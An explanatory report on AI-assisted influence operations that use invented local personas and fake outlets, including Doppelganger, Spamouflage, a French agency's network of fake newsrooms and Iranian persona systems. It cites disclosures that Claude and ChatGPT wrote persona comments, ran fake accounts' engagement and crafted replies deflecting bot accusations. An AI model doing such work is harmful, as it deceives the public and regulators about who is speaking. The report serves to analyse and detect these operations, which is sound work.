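Audience personas are based on research on readers or listeners. Bennett, who directed a network that supplied scripts to 500 radio stations in more than 70 countries, treats audience research as a separate stage before scriptwriting. Her network had a potential audience of some 440 million people, so it relied on the stations to know their own listeners. A persona condenses such knowledge into one imagined person. If the alliance's planners know that many bakers in Hesse run small family shops and distrust Brussels, "Sabine, 48" helps the writer keep those bakers in mind. The risk is that the planning sheet already contains everything needed to create a false byline. A client who asks a model to write *for* Sabine wants ordinary localization,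 but one who asks it to write *as* Sabine, for publication, wants something close to version B.

With a template letter, the organisation drafts a message to a politician or regulator, and the supporter reads it, edits it if she wants, and sends it under her own name. Traditionally the copies were nearly identical, so the politician's staff could tell that somebody had organised them. Software can now remove that clue. CiviClick, a company in Washington, offers AI "message assistance" to produce custom letters instead of repetitive ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026). A supporter who reads her custom letter and sends it still endorses its message. But if the organiser varies the wording to make the letters look spontaneous, the campaign is moving towards the cyborg propaganda described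 earlier.

Planning Magazine mentions a British service that lets a citizen register an objection to, say, housing projects, then automatically sends it to every project under review. The objector is real and asked for this. But since the objection goes to every project, good or bad, a council should count it as one resident's dislike of housing rather than as separate evidence against each project.

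Press officers routinely draft quotes. The alliance's office might write two sentences about feed prices for its real Polish member, who strikes out the one he disagrees with and approves the other by email. He is responsible for the quote, much as a minister is for a ghostwritten speech, provided he approves it before anyone publishes it. A careful request for such quotes leaves the name blank or gives the name of someone who will see the draft. GMWatch, a site that campaigns against genetically modified crops, alleges that the glyphosate campaign included a ghostwritten plea in the name of a French farmer, which later disappeared from the web. Even if the farmer approved every word, readers would still have wanted to know who wrote it.

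Charities often change the names of people who tell them about abuse or illness. A note such as "name changed for her safety" is enough to disclose the change. A composite witness, who combines several people's experiences, needs a fuller explanation. If a charity attributes one woman's eviction and another woman's illness to "Maria", every detail may be true, but nobody suffered both, and the reader may draw conclusions from the combination.

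The clearest rules on this come from Farm Radio International, which localizes farming advice rather than political messages but uses the same technique. African journalists write the scripts in its *Interviews* from real conversations with farmers and experts, and stations elsewhere translate, adapt and perform them. A station may change the farmer's name and village, but it has to tell its listeners. The charity's guide calls it "fraudulent" to present the altered interview as if it had really happened. *Growing New Rice for Africa*, a Farm Radio International script with invented names that draws on actual interviews in Ghana, asks stations to announce at the beginning that the voices belong to actors. The guide also advises choosing a very uncommon name for the farmer, so that listeners don't take him for someone they know. Whoever writes version B would want the opposite, a name that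 sounds like a neighbour's. The guide's preferred solution, though it costs more, is to interview local farmers.

Viewers generally know that an actor in an advertisement is saying what the sponsor wrote. They may not know it if the actor claims to be a satisfied customer, which is why many countries have rules against fake testimonials. Mascots carry less risk because nobody mistakes a character like Smokey Bear, who asks Americans to prevent forest fires, for someone speaking independently. A cartoon baker with a surname and a home town would be slightly more likely to mislead viewers, but placing the sponsor's logo beside her would usually prevent that.

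Localized drama comes closest to the structure of version B. The Communication Initiative, a network for people who work on communication and development, describes how the South African radio drama *Soul City* used one storyline in nine broadcast regions, with different settings, character names and languages in each. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, also uses fictional characters in its television and radio dramas, partly to promote women's empowerment. *Inspirational women and girls in our dramas* (Sweetland, 2017) presents some of these characters.

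Farm Radio's guide describes how a team at a station in Tamale, in northern Ghana, adapted a drama about growing cowpea alongside cereals. They replaced Christian names with Muslim ones, changed place names and some characters' gender, and specified a local drum where the script called for a drum. The actors translated the script loosely into Dagbani rather than word for word. Someone in another region might hear the same advice from a different invented farmer. This deceives nobody as long as listeners know they are hearing a play. A party could promote a tax reform in the same way if it told listeners it was a drama and put its name on it.

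Hosts can fail to follow this convention in live broadcasts. The guide also describes two hosts in Kintampo, in central Ghana, who sometimes read out the parts of farmer and interviewer in Twi, with names and places changed to suit Ghana. This is a dramatized interview if they introduce it with a sentence saying so, but otherwise it is the simulated interview that the guide forbids. Even with an introduction, a listener who tunes in halfway through could be misled.

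### Real names without consent

In the most damaging corporate cases, the people are real, unlike the invented baker, but have not agreed to the message. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission was preparing to repeal its "net neutrality" rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the Attorney General of New York later found that Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that submitted 8.5 million fake comments. The coalition had hired six firms to collect comments from the public by offering prizes such as gift cards, but the firms attached real people's names to comments without their consent.

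The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) reports that the firms took names and addresses from lists they already had, and that one copied information stolen in a data breach and posted online. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law. But she criticised the organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role. The chain of contractors meant that the client could order "public support" without seeing how anyone obtained it.

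A more recent case from California is much less certain. In 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles region received more than 20,000 comments against rules to phase down gas heaters. A typical agenda item receives fewer than ten. The regulator's board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. A consultant whose lobbying firm represents the parent company of the local gas utility had run the campaign through CiviClick. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the regulator's staff wrote to 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, of whom two confirmed their comments and three said they knew nothing about them.

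In a Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), supporters of the rules wrote that a majority of the respondents had not submitted the comments. That is true, but the majority was three out of five people. Even if those five were typical of all the senders, the true share of unauthorised comments could be anywhere between about 15% and 95%.

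Other signs are suggestive. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address but looked as if different people had sent them, though software that sends mail on supporters' behalf could produce the same pattern. One message thanked the agency's director for opposing a rule that the agency had written. CiviClick's chief executive told the magazine *Campaigns & Elections* that the company had contacted over half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. If so, about one in 25 responded, which is plausible for people who had signed up to support campaigns. The chief executive suggested to the Los Angeles Times that people who denied writing might have forgotten, and he denied that AI had written the letters. The regulator called its check inconclusive.

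The evidence is stronger for a smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area. An organiser submitted dozens of comments against clean air rules, and ten of the people named as senders said they had sent nothing. Forgetfulness is unlikely to explain so many denials. Sierra Club (2026), an environmental group that supports such rules, identifies the organiser as the Common Sense Coalition. A business association whose members include Chevron backs the coalition, which used Speak4, another AI-assisted platform.

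The New York Attorney General's investigation exposed the forged net neutrality comments. In California, the strongest evidence came from people who denied sending the messages in their names. The wording alone could not have settled the matter, because a letter that a supporter has read and approved can be identical to one that a contractor sends in her name without her consent. An AI model that drafts 50 letters with blank signature lines has less to go on than the regulator, because the letters don't yet have named senders who could be asked.

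## How did Doppelganger and Spamouflage speak to different countries?

Both operations addressed foreign readers through accounts that posed as local people. The Russian operation, Doppelganger, is better documented because investigators and journalists obtained planning papers from a Moscow company that ran much of it. The papers include orders for comments by invented Germans and Americans. For the Chinese operation, Spamouflage, the evidence is mostly the posts themselves, plus what one person linked to Chinese law enforcement typed into ChatGPT in 2025.

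### Who ran Doppelganger

EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels group that studies disinformation, exposed the operation in September 2022 and named it Doppelganger. *Doppelganger* (Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues, 2022) reported that it had been running since at least May of that year and had copied at least 17 news sites, including Germany's Bild, Italy's Ansa and Britain's Guardian. The operators bought web addresses similar to the real ones and copied the sites' designs. According to ISD's *Pro-Kremlin Network Impersonates Legitimate Websites and Floods Social Media with Lies*, one fake Spiegel address matched the real one except that it ended in .ltd instead of .de.

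Two years later an FBI agent asked a court for permission to seize 32 such domains. In the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), the agent alleges that three Russian organisations had run Doppelganger since at least 2022, under the direction of Sergei Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of staff in President Putin's office. The Social Design Agency, a public relations company specialising in election campaigns, and its sister company Structura handled the copied newspapers. The third organisation, ANO Dialog, ran its own news brands, which posed as independent.

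An affidavit presents one side of a case, and the agent inferred some identities from initials in meeting notes, such as Kiriyenko's from "SVK". But other evidence supports the affidavit. The European Union had already sanctioned all three organisations in July 2023. *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) describes the "Factory of Fakes", a leak of thousands of Social Design Agency files that Süddeutsche Zeitung and Delfi Estonia obtained and first reported.

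### "From a German to a German"

The choice of countries depended partly on what would interest the client. Ilya Gambashidze, who led the Social Design Agency, took notes at a July 2022 meeting with the Presidential Administration. According to these notes, the participants had first persuaded someone, probably Kiriyenko, to accept five countries, but he now refused. The group settled on Germany, reasoning that "the Germans are more dependent than the French". The notes also mention a news site assigned the name Russian Reliable News. The planners changed "Russian" to "Recent", so the title no longer revealed the site's Russian origin.

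Notes from another meeting, in January 2023, contain an instruction that a narrative should come "from a German to a German" and "from a Frenchman to a Frenchman". This instruction concerns the speaker rather than the language, and it is close to a general order for messages like version B of the grain appeal.

The leaked files include examples of such orders. VSquare, an investigative outlet covering central Europe, quotes one that begins, "Write a comment from a 38-year-old German woman". Ukrinform's *Putin’s troll factory leak exposes Russian campaign to undermine Ukraine, manipulate EU* reports that she was to say Germany is losing its industry and strong economy and should stop wasting money on Ukraine. A second order, quoted in The Deep Dive's *Inside Russia’s Secret Propaganda Army Manipulating Europe’s Far-Right and Targeting Ukraine*, was for 400 characters from a 38-year-old American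 woman with a view on military aid to Ukraine and Israel.

The German and American women are the same age and look like products of one template, but on this evidence their comments were not translations of each other. The German woman worries about industry and the American about military aid, and both comments share the theme that their country does too much for Ukraine. *Engineering Human Souls*, a newsletter article on the leak by pdjukes, adds a patriotic French voter who is angry about migration and a Slovak who doubts the case for supporting Ukraine. These sketches read much like audience personas, but the agency meant to speak in public as these characters.

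The planners sometimes wanted different messages for different groups within one country. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, reports that in Latvia the planners hoped to turn Russian speakers against Ukrainian refugees and to persuade everyone else that confrontation with Russia leads to poverty. A legitimate party also tells pensioners and students different things about one programme, but it does so under its own name, so a journalist can compare the two leaflets and ask the party about them.

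### From a theme in Moscow to a comment abroad

The affidavit and its exhibits show most of the steps a message went through, starting with a theme. For Germany, the agency listed three themes, including that the United States is behind everything, and 43 ideas for conveying them, each with a target audience and a format. One idea was a screenshot of a news item announcing that Chancellor Scholz had become employee of the month at the US embassy.

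Writers then produced an article. A 26-page manual for a campaign aimed at Ukrainians specifies texts of 2,000 to 5,000 characters, each delivered with ten comments and three social media teasers. The comments, presented as readers' reactions, were written before the article had any readers, so they are not evidence of what readers thought.

At least some articles were then translated. The agency held at least 27 invoices from translators, which list the files by name, and many of the names appear to match headlines on the copied news sites. One file on an invoice from December 2023 was called "Middle East Coalition of US Allies Crumbles". An article on a copy of the Washington Post's site had the same headline, with "like a House of Cards" added. The job may not have looked odd to the translator, who received an opinionated piece about foreign policy and sent it back in another language.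 The invoices don't show whether the translators knew more than that.

The next step was to publish the articles under a false source. Articles on the copied Washington Post site carried the name and photograph of a real Post journalist who had not written them, and the links around the text led to the genuine site. ANO Dialog invented outlets instead of copying them. It used a single customer account at a domain seller to lease three sites that readers in three countries had no reason to connect: an English-language site that posed as Israeli, a German-language site on international news and a French-language site with a legal slant.

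Some of the sites were less well adapted to their audience. One brand aimed at Germans was called Journalisten Freikorps. The Freikorps were paramilitary units, many of whose former members rose to power in the Nazi party, so the name was an odd choice for an operation that accused Ukraine of Nazism. Another site used in Germany had an address containing the words "help to migrant", which is broken English rather than German.

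Few people could have found the copied articles by chance, because search engines generally did not list them and visitors who typed in the bare address got an error or an empty page. The operators therefore bought advertisements, but relied mainly on fake residents who posted comments linking to individual articles. One document pairs an article headed "U.S. Loses Its Position as a World Leader by Making Too Many Mistakes" with suggested comments written as if by Americans "living in a small town".

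The manual for Ukraine describes the most systematic localization in the files. For each of 20 regions, staff were to list 50 online communities whose members reliably lived there, such as town forums and pages for local sports fans. The picture or meme could stay the same everywhere, but each region would get its own introductory comment with local characteristics, which would make the material more credible, according to the manual. The target was 50,000 such comments a month. The people paying for these invented speakers believed that being local earns trust and were ready to organise 20 versions of a comment on that basis, but their belief doesn't show that the method works.

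Other plans called for invented speakers who would be used for longer. One project called for 200 Twitter accounts, four for each American state, two active and two dormant. A fictitious supporter of a political party would run each active account on behalf of "a community of local activists". A project for Israel, with a website in Hebrew, Russian and English, included a cover story, called a "legend", that selfless Israeli activists had made the site and some of them preferred to remain anonymous. This would give invented people the respectability of a real person who uses a pseudonym, such as "Olga".

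These are plans and sales documents, and the affidavit doesn't show that the agency carried all of them out. The agency also had a client to impress, and in one paper it listed 15 foreign publications about the operation, including statements by Meta and the French government, as a sign that Western countries were "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project". Another paper sets a target of 1,000 comments a day per country. The comments were meant to make readers think, "really, why do WE need to help Ukraine?" In each country, "we" would mean the reader's own nation, and the commenter would seem to belong to it. But the target counts comments posted, so the agency could meet it without persuading anyone.

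### What the accounts looked like from outside

OpenAI's *Operation "Doppelganger"* (2024) reports that the company banned four clusters of accounts that were doing part of this work and apparently belonged to separate teams.

| Work done with OpenAI's models | Languages | Where the texts appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Short comments | English, French, German, Italian, Polish | X and 9GAG, a site for sharing memes |
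| Translation of original Russian articles, and comments about them | English, French | Recent Reliable News and social media |
| Writing, proofreading and correcting articles | French | A French-language Doppelganger site |
| Short posts based on articles from a Doppelganger site | German | A Facebook page and group named after the site |

The translations from Russian are firm evidence that texts moved from one language to another, although OpenAI doesn't report whether any one article was translated into both English and French. The short comments in five languages made the same kinds of argument, for instance that Russia is an important economic partner for Europe, or that leaders who criticise Russia have lost touch with their voters. But OpenAI doesn't claim that the same comment appeared in more than one language.

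Most of the personas behind these comments were barely developed. On X, an account typically posted once or twice and then stopped. On 9GAG, the profile picture was usually a celebrity or a cat. The accounts there posted in channels on sport, pets and dating, and one put a remark about Ukraine under "Motor Vehicles". Three to five other accounts would reply with "lol" or "hahaha", and these accounts reacted only to the campaign's own posts. Real users often called them bots.

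The operators also made a mistake with geofencing, which shows a web page only to visitors from a chosen country. It should have let Germans see the German articles and kept out investigators elsewhere. Instead, some English, German and Polish articles opened only for visitors with a French internet address, so a German who clicked on the commenter's link couldn't have read the article.

Engagement was poor. A typical 9GAG post got five to ten upvotes, mainly from the campaign's own accounts, and between 15 and 200 downvotes. Typical posts on X had around 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, which suggests the sharing was automated. OpenAI put the activity in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, which covers activity that appears on several platforms but doesn't spread on any of them.

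By early 2025 the output was larger. In *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content*, DFRLab, a research group that investigates online manipulation, counted nine languages on four platforms: X, TikTok, 9GAG and America's Best Pics and Videos. The count covers both Doppelganger and a parallel operation called Undercut, so it overstates Doppelganger's range if only Undercut used one of the languages or platforms.

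In two months, DFRLab found 9,184 X accounts that had posted sets of four captioned pictures. Together they had made only 10,066 such posts, or about 1.1 each, similar to what OpenAI had seen a year earlier. By late February 2025, X had suspended 95% of these accounts. A Social Design Agency proposal for the United States had called for "perishable" accounts to post the comments. If each account also posted only about 1.1 comments, the target of 30,000 comments a month for one country would take roughly 27,000 accounts, leaving no time to write biographies for them.

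The accounts that lasted longer tended to reveal that they were fake. Nine of them posted in Turkish, Polish, Russian and Ukrainian before all switching to German around November 2024. On TikTok, 24 accounts promised "bright videos, important news and topical issues" in their channel descriptions, and DFRLab found similar wording in French, Polish, Russian and German, though this repeated text was hardly political. One account that posted in French used the name of Franka Potente, a German actress. Several unrelated videos also had the same admiring comments in Russian.

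The videos DFRLab examined come closer to repeating the same political message in several languages. DFRLab found traces of narration that had apparently been translated and reposted with similar pictures, including a French and a German version. The speaker was usually a synthetic voice rather than an invented resident.

The TikTok accounts had collected more than 8.1 million views, far more than anything in OpenAI's report. But they had only 14,402 followers, and DFRLab suspected that the network had inflated its figures. Even real views might have lasted only a second or two. All but two of the accounts were gone by the end of February.

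### Spamouflage

Spamouflage has been active since 2017. Graphika named it in 2019 for the way its accounts hid political posts among spam. The network praises the Chinese government and attacks its critics, and since the early 2020s it has also commented on American and Taiwanese politics.

In August 2023 Meta removed more than 7,700 Spamouflage accounts from Facebook and linked the network to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. Meta had traced its activity to over 50 platforms and forums. The network targeted Taiwan, the United States, Australia, Britain, Japan and Chinese speakers around the world. By May 2024 its operators had also used OpenAI's models to write in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean.

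Some of the comments Meta found were in the first person, and the operators had apparently pasted them from a numbered list. This suggests a different method from the Social Design Agency's. The agency's order first describes the speaker, a woman of 38, and the writer then decides what she would say. With a numbered list, somebody writes the opinions first, and the speaker is whichever account posts the next item. Such a comment can be in good English and still contain nothing that only an American, or one particular American, would know.

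Later Spamouflage accounts had more individual identities. In September 2024 Graphika described 15 accounts on X and one on TikTok whose operators claimed to be American citizens or US-based peace and human rights campaigners. The accounts expressed frustration with American politics before that year's presidential election. Graphika also tied Harlan Report, a supposed American news outlet, to the network. One of the outlet's TikTok videos drew about 1.5 million views, an audience the rest of the network had very rarely matched.

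### A Japanese hashtag that nobody would say

In October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help discrediting Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links the user to Chinese law enforcement and describes the plan. The user wanted negative comments about Takaichi, complaints about the cost of living, accusations of far-right sympathies, anger about American tariffs, and praise for conditions in Inner Mongolia. On immigration, the user suggested using fake email accounts to pose as foreign residents of Japan and complain to Japanese politicians.

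Those residents are unusual among invented local speakers because they were meant to be foreigners living in Japan. A slightly foreign turn of phrase would have made them more believable. OpenAI doesn't report whether anybody sent the emails.

ChatGPT refused to help with the plan. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, without the part about Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operators had launched several hashtags, including *uyoku kyōseisha* ("right-wing symbiont"). OpenAI's investigators found a small number of uses of that hashtag on X, Blogspot and Pixiv (a Japanese art-sharing site), next to memes about Takaichi's alleged far-right connections.

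The phrase was understandable but stiff. In November a more idiomatic version appeared, *uyoku no kyōseisha*, with the particle *no* joining the two nouns. Accounts posted the same memes with it. A YouTube channel uploaded one video of Takaichi three times, under an English title, then the first hashtag, then the second. By the end of November, none of the three uploads had more than four views. OpenAI concluded that the same operators had probably updated their own slogan. Someone seems to have noticed that the Japanese was unnatural and corrected it, as a localization editor would.

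Other parts of the campaign stayed uncorrected. One meme about American beef had a Japanese caption but a Chinese title. One X account accused Takaichi of warmongering in five posts with the original hashtag. Its only earlier activity, ten months before, was a series of replies attacking a human rights group and a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, so anyone who scrolled down had reason to wonder why it was interested in Japanese politics.

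Apart from YouTube, the highest count OpenAI found was 108 views for a meme on Pixiv. Most of the tweets and Pixiv posts had no reactions. These figures may understate the campaign's reach, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, and OpenAI could only look for what remained.

This activity is likely connected to Spamouflage. The user also mentioned a website naming Chinese dissidents that OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in 2024, and the choice of Blogspot and Pixiv resembles what Meta reported in 2023. Meta, too, had linked Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. But these are resemblances and overlaps, and the public evidence doesn't include a record of one team running both operations.

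### How the two compare

| | Doppelganger | Spamouflage, including the Takaichi campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Same text or same theme? | Translated articles, some apparently translated videos; comments with shared themes | Repeated memes and one repeated video; otherwise shared themes |
| Depth of adaptation | Separate grievances by country, and by region in the plan for Ukraine | Local politicians and issues, in language that operators sometimes had to correct |
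| Solidity of the speakers | Mostly accounts with one or two posts | Mostly thin accounts, with a few more developed Americans |
| Reach | Little engagement on X and 9GAG; millions of possibly inflated views on TikTok | Usually close to none, with an exception of about 1.5 million views |

Neither operation provides a clear public example of one political comment translated into several languages and attributed to a different invented resident in each. Each part of that pattern was at least planned. Doppelganger's staff translated articles and ordered comments in the voices of imaginary Germans and Americans, and the manual for Ukraine proposed a separate introduction to the same meme for each region, though this may never have been carried out. The comments that researchers can compare across countries share an aim and a few arguments, but they appear to have been written separately. Version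 B of the grain appeal, in which five speakers cite the same 20 cents, fits the pattern more neatly than either operation does.

One likely reason is that a person can write a new 400-character complaint in a few minutes and an AI model can do it in a few seconds, so reusing the German woman's words for the American would save little. Articles and videos take more work to make, and Doppelganger translated those. Whether a message repeats across languages is therefore weak evidence of whether it is deceptive, since these comments were not reused and Volt prints identical paragraphs in several countries under its own name.

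Doppelganger's leaked planning documents show much more adaptation to local audiences than its posts do. The planners distinguished Latvians by language and Ukrainians by region, yet the published work included misdirected geofences and a French persona with a German film star's name. Spamouflage seems to have planned less for each audience, but the evidence is lopsided because no comparable archive of its orders has leaked. The corrected hashtag at least shows that its operators could improve. Clumsy language is an unreliable sign of a foreign operation, because an editor or a current AI model can quickly fix it.

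The invented identities were flimsy in both operations, but this mattered less than it might seem. Sabine K. of Kassel would need a real bakery to convince a journalist who called, whereas a commenter under a news post needs only a name and a plausible sentence, because most people never open the profile. Readers notice the weakness only when they open it, as 9GAG's users did when they called the accounts bots.

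Both operations mostly reached their own accounts. According to pdjukes, one internal Social Design Agency document set the goal for Germany as 20% in the polls for the far-right AfD. That target is convenient for a contractor, which could claim credit for a rise in support even if it had causes other than fake comments.

### Both operations in 2026

The Social Design Agency has continued its work despite exposure and sanctions. CeMAS (2024), a German research centre on online extremism, reported that Doppelganger persisted in Germany despite countermeasures. A newer leak later reached Delfi Estonia, which shared it with other journalists. VSquare reports that the documents connect the agency and the Presidential Administration to a provocation for which a Serbian court convicted three men, so the agency's work is not limited to online activity. In *Recent Social Design Agency leak points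 to Storm-1516 coordination*, gnidaproject finds proposals in the leaked material for operations against Armenia, Ukraine, Israel and EU countries.

*Projects 2026*, a leaked plan published in translation on the blog of exiled Kremlin critic Khodorkovsky, describes another multilingual outlet, this time a think-tank website. The agency says it has launched the English version and plans similar sites in German, French and Spanish once technicians finish concealing the first site's origin. Nobody has verified these claims, but the plan fits the agency's earlier practice of copying one concept from country to country and using a false source for each.

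On the Chinese side, the ChatGPT user described what the reports called "cyber special operations", with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and over 100 tactics. OpenAI matched some of these claims to online activity but could not check others. The staff also ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers, where no outside company can read the prompts. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead without ChatGPT, and OpenAI learned of it because the user later returned to ChatGPT to have the report on it edited.

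## Who else has used the method, and what did they ask AI models to write?

A French advertising agency, several Iranian propaganda institutions, Russian and Chinese operators and the US military have addressed audiences through invented people or outlets. Many used ChatGPT or Claude, so there is some record of their requests as well as their posts. Few of the requests resemble version B of the grain appeal, which has a different invented resident for each language. Operators more often asked for a slanted news story or a batch of comments, and some requests didn't show who would appear to be speaking.

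### One agency behind 70 newsrooms

The closest match to publishing one message through many false local sources is the network of LKM Company, the French digital advertising agency mentioned earlier. Anthropic labels the network GTG-54002. Within ten weeks in mid-2025, the operators registered web addresses for about 70 news sites, each with a matching X account. More than 250 other X accounts, many with AI-generated profile photos, spread the articles and commented on them. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site.

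Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and based others on the work of real journalists. The prompts always specified the same layout, an exact character limit, three or four links to other pages on the site, and a format that software could read and publish automatically. The agency designed the articles partly to make its sites rank higher in search results. An honest publisher might also set all of these requirements.

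The political instructions are harder to explain innocently. The agency had Claude add a political angle to stories that had none, and it moved stories to unrelated regions without their original context. It also ordered opposite political versions of the same story for different audiences. In the grain example, one site would report that the quota threatens bakers and another that it will save farmers, both from the same press release. So the network did more than spread a shared message, and an investigator who searched all 70 sites for one opinion would have missed much of its work.

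Anthropic concludes from these shifting positions that the agency sold influence to whoever paid. This conclusion is plausible, but Anthropic could not confirm who the customers were. Some signs pointed to a client with a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) and Rwanda, though Anthropic found no evidence that a government directed the work.

The clearest shared message was also about that conflict. On 11 September 2025, sites in the network published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. The agency had adjusted the tone of each article for readers in a different region, and its X accounts circulated the links. Anthropic doesn't report how many sites took part or in how many languages.

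Real newspapers also publish near-identical articles within minutes of each other when they take a story from a news agency such as Reuters. But they normally credit the agency, and readers can verify that the newspapers and their reporters exist. The French network's articles carried the names of invented journalists, and all the sites ran on the same hidden infrastructure, so the timing was one of several signs.

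The network published 318 articles on the DRC, usually in support of its government. Anthropic describes this as a heavy focus, although they make up under 4% of the network's articles. The emphasis is clearer on social media. The Congolese news page was for a time the operation's most popular account, and most of the fake accounts that followed the network in its first weeks had ties to the DRC. Few real readers engaged with any of this content.

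An invented baker misleads readers by claiming to know about flour prices from her own work, while an invented journalist misleads them by claiming that somebody independent looked into the matter and thought it worth reporting. If the Open Grain Alliance had hired LKM, five fake local papers could each have reported that "bakers fear the quota" without inventing any bakers.

A company in Istanbul used Claude to run a similar outlet, Malaysia Pulse. Its software removed references to the origin of articles from foreign state-aligned media, including China's Xinhua and Russia's Sputnik, and the site presented the articles as independent Malaysian reporting. Rewriting an agency report for local readers is ordinary newsroom work, but removing its source changes who readers think they are hearing from.

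### Invented people in the request itself

Three Iranian accounts came closer to asking for version B outright. Anthropic, which groups them as GTG-34001, linked each user to a state propaganda institution: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, an Islamic propaganda office in Mashhad, and the Bina Cultural Observatory. The users had Claude write campaign plans, persona systems and schedules for spreading posts. They also used it to turn official intelligence bulletins into tailored texts in Persian, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English. A broader plan covered 20 languages.

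In the Iranian requests, users asked Claude to make posts look like the work of foreign writers or independent news sources, and to make hashtag campaigns look as though ordinary citizens had started them. This set the requests apart from the work of Amnesty or Avaaz, which the number of languages alone would not have done. One user wrote that the role of Iran's cultural attachés should be "not to be the narrator, but the director" of these stories. In the terms used here, the institution would remain the sender while somebody else appeared to be the speaker.

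The requests are better evidence of what the operation planned than of what it did abroad. Anthropic found the content on several platforms, but its clearest published examples are from Eitaa, an Iranian messaging service, where channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards addressed Persian speakers. Anthropic doesn't show that the Spanish or Malay versions reached anyone. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the operation also attributed false claims to real foreign research institutes: CSIS, Brookings and RAND.

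A commercial service that Anthropic closed down in 2025 went further in using invented people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with a persona and a set political alignment. The Hacker News (2025), quoting Anthropic's fuller account of the case, reports that the operator stored the personas as structured data so that software could track each one's attributes, themes and past interactions. When a real user posted, Claude decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore the post. Claude also wrote the comments, using the persona's voice and native language. The operator's instructions called for humour and sarcasm if anyone accused the accounts of being bots.

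These accounts carried different messages for different clients. The Hacker News lists at least four campaigns. Some promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation, while others supported Albanian or Kenyan political figures. The method for creating believable residents stayed the same from country to country. A search for one translated text would therefore have found little, even though invented speakers were what the operation sold.

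Anthropic reports that the personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. That figure may include every stranger whose post a persona liked, so the actual audience may have been smaller. No post went viral, and the operator seems to have preferred steady contact and moderate opinions. That makes the personas harder to notice than a large group of new accounts posting angry messages.

Operators can also invent many speakers from one country. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign it calls "Data Center Bandwagon", probably run by staff at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The operators prompted ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese to write comments in English and Chinese as if from Americans of various backgrounds. Many of the comments argued that data centres were raising household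 electricity bills, and appeared on X beside links to genuine news reports.

OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has an interest in how this debate turns out. It acknowledges that the operators were exploiting worries Americans already had. Those worries may be justified, even though the operators invented the Americans who voiced them in these comments.

The same operators wrote to a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer, while posing as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. The messages encouraged the YouTuber to talk about America's failures. Readers usually see only one invented resident, but this YouTuber could have seen several and concluded that many immigrants wanted to hear about those failures.

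The invented identity is sometimes foreign to the audience. In OpenAI's "No Bell" case, a user who probably worked from Russia produced articles that appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a PhD from the University of Bergen in Norway. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norway's research database or the university's library. His photo also appeared on a Russian legal networking site, on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles. The operator apparently expected a European expert to be more persuasive than a resident of each country, and could reuse him anywhere without changing his biography.

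### Comments ordered by the batch

Some requests don't specify a character. The main user in "Fish Food", another case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, had links to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers to its main Telegram channel. The user wrote a single prompt and received seven tweets. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts, none of which declared a connection to Rybar.

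A social media manager might ask an AI model for seven tweets to choose the best one, or to have one for each day of the week. That request could be worded exactly like the Fish Food prompt. The deception becomes visible only when six supposedly unconnected accounts publish the results.

Some of those accounts might have belonged to real sympathisers or paid posters who received their words from the network, rather than to invented people. OpenAI could not establish how the texts got from ChatGPT to X, and the accounts also seem to have posted material that its models hadn't written. Real account holders would make this partly cyborg propaganda, though the prompt would be the same whether the people were real or invented.

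The most viewed of the six tweets had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably affected the tweets' reach more than the use of AI to write them. This seems right, but something else must have contributed too, because the larger account had roughly 725 times as many followers and its tweet got more than 2,600 times as many views.

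Four Telegram channels posted texts from another batch. The second post quoted the first, and the fourth quoted the third. Anyone who saw a pair would have thought that one channel had read the other and found it worth repeating, but both texts came from the same user. The quoting imitates agreement that would be evidence if the second speaker had really considered the first one's argument.

OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes larger requests for bulk text. Users who probably worked from China asked for set numbers of short, casual comments. They mostly wanted English but also asked for Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. The recurring complaint was that the United States dominated others and betrayed its allies for profit. OpenAI doesn't say whether any Italian comment repeated a Japanese one.

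Two of the instructions revealed more than the choice of languages did. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a discussion. The operators also asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but not China or its leader, Xi Jinping. This would have kept China out of sight in a campaign that served its interests, though a cartoonist could also have ordinary reasons for that choice. The posts appeared only on X and got little or no response.

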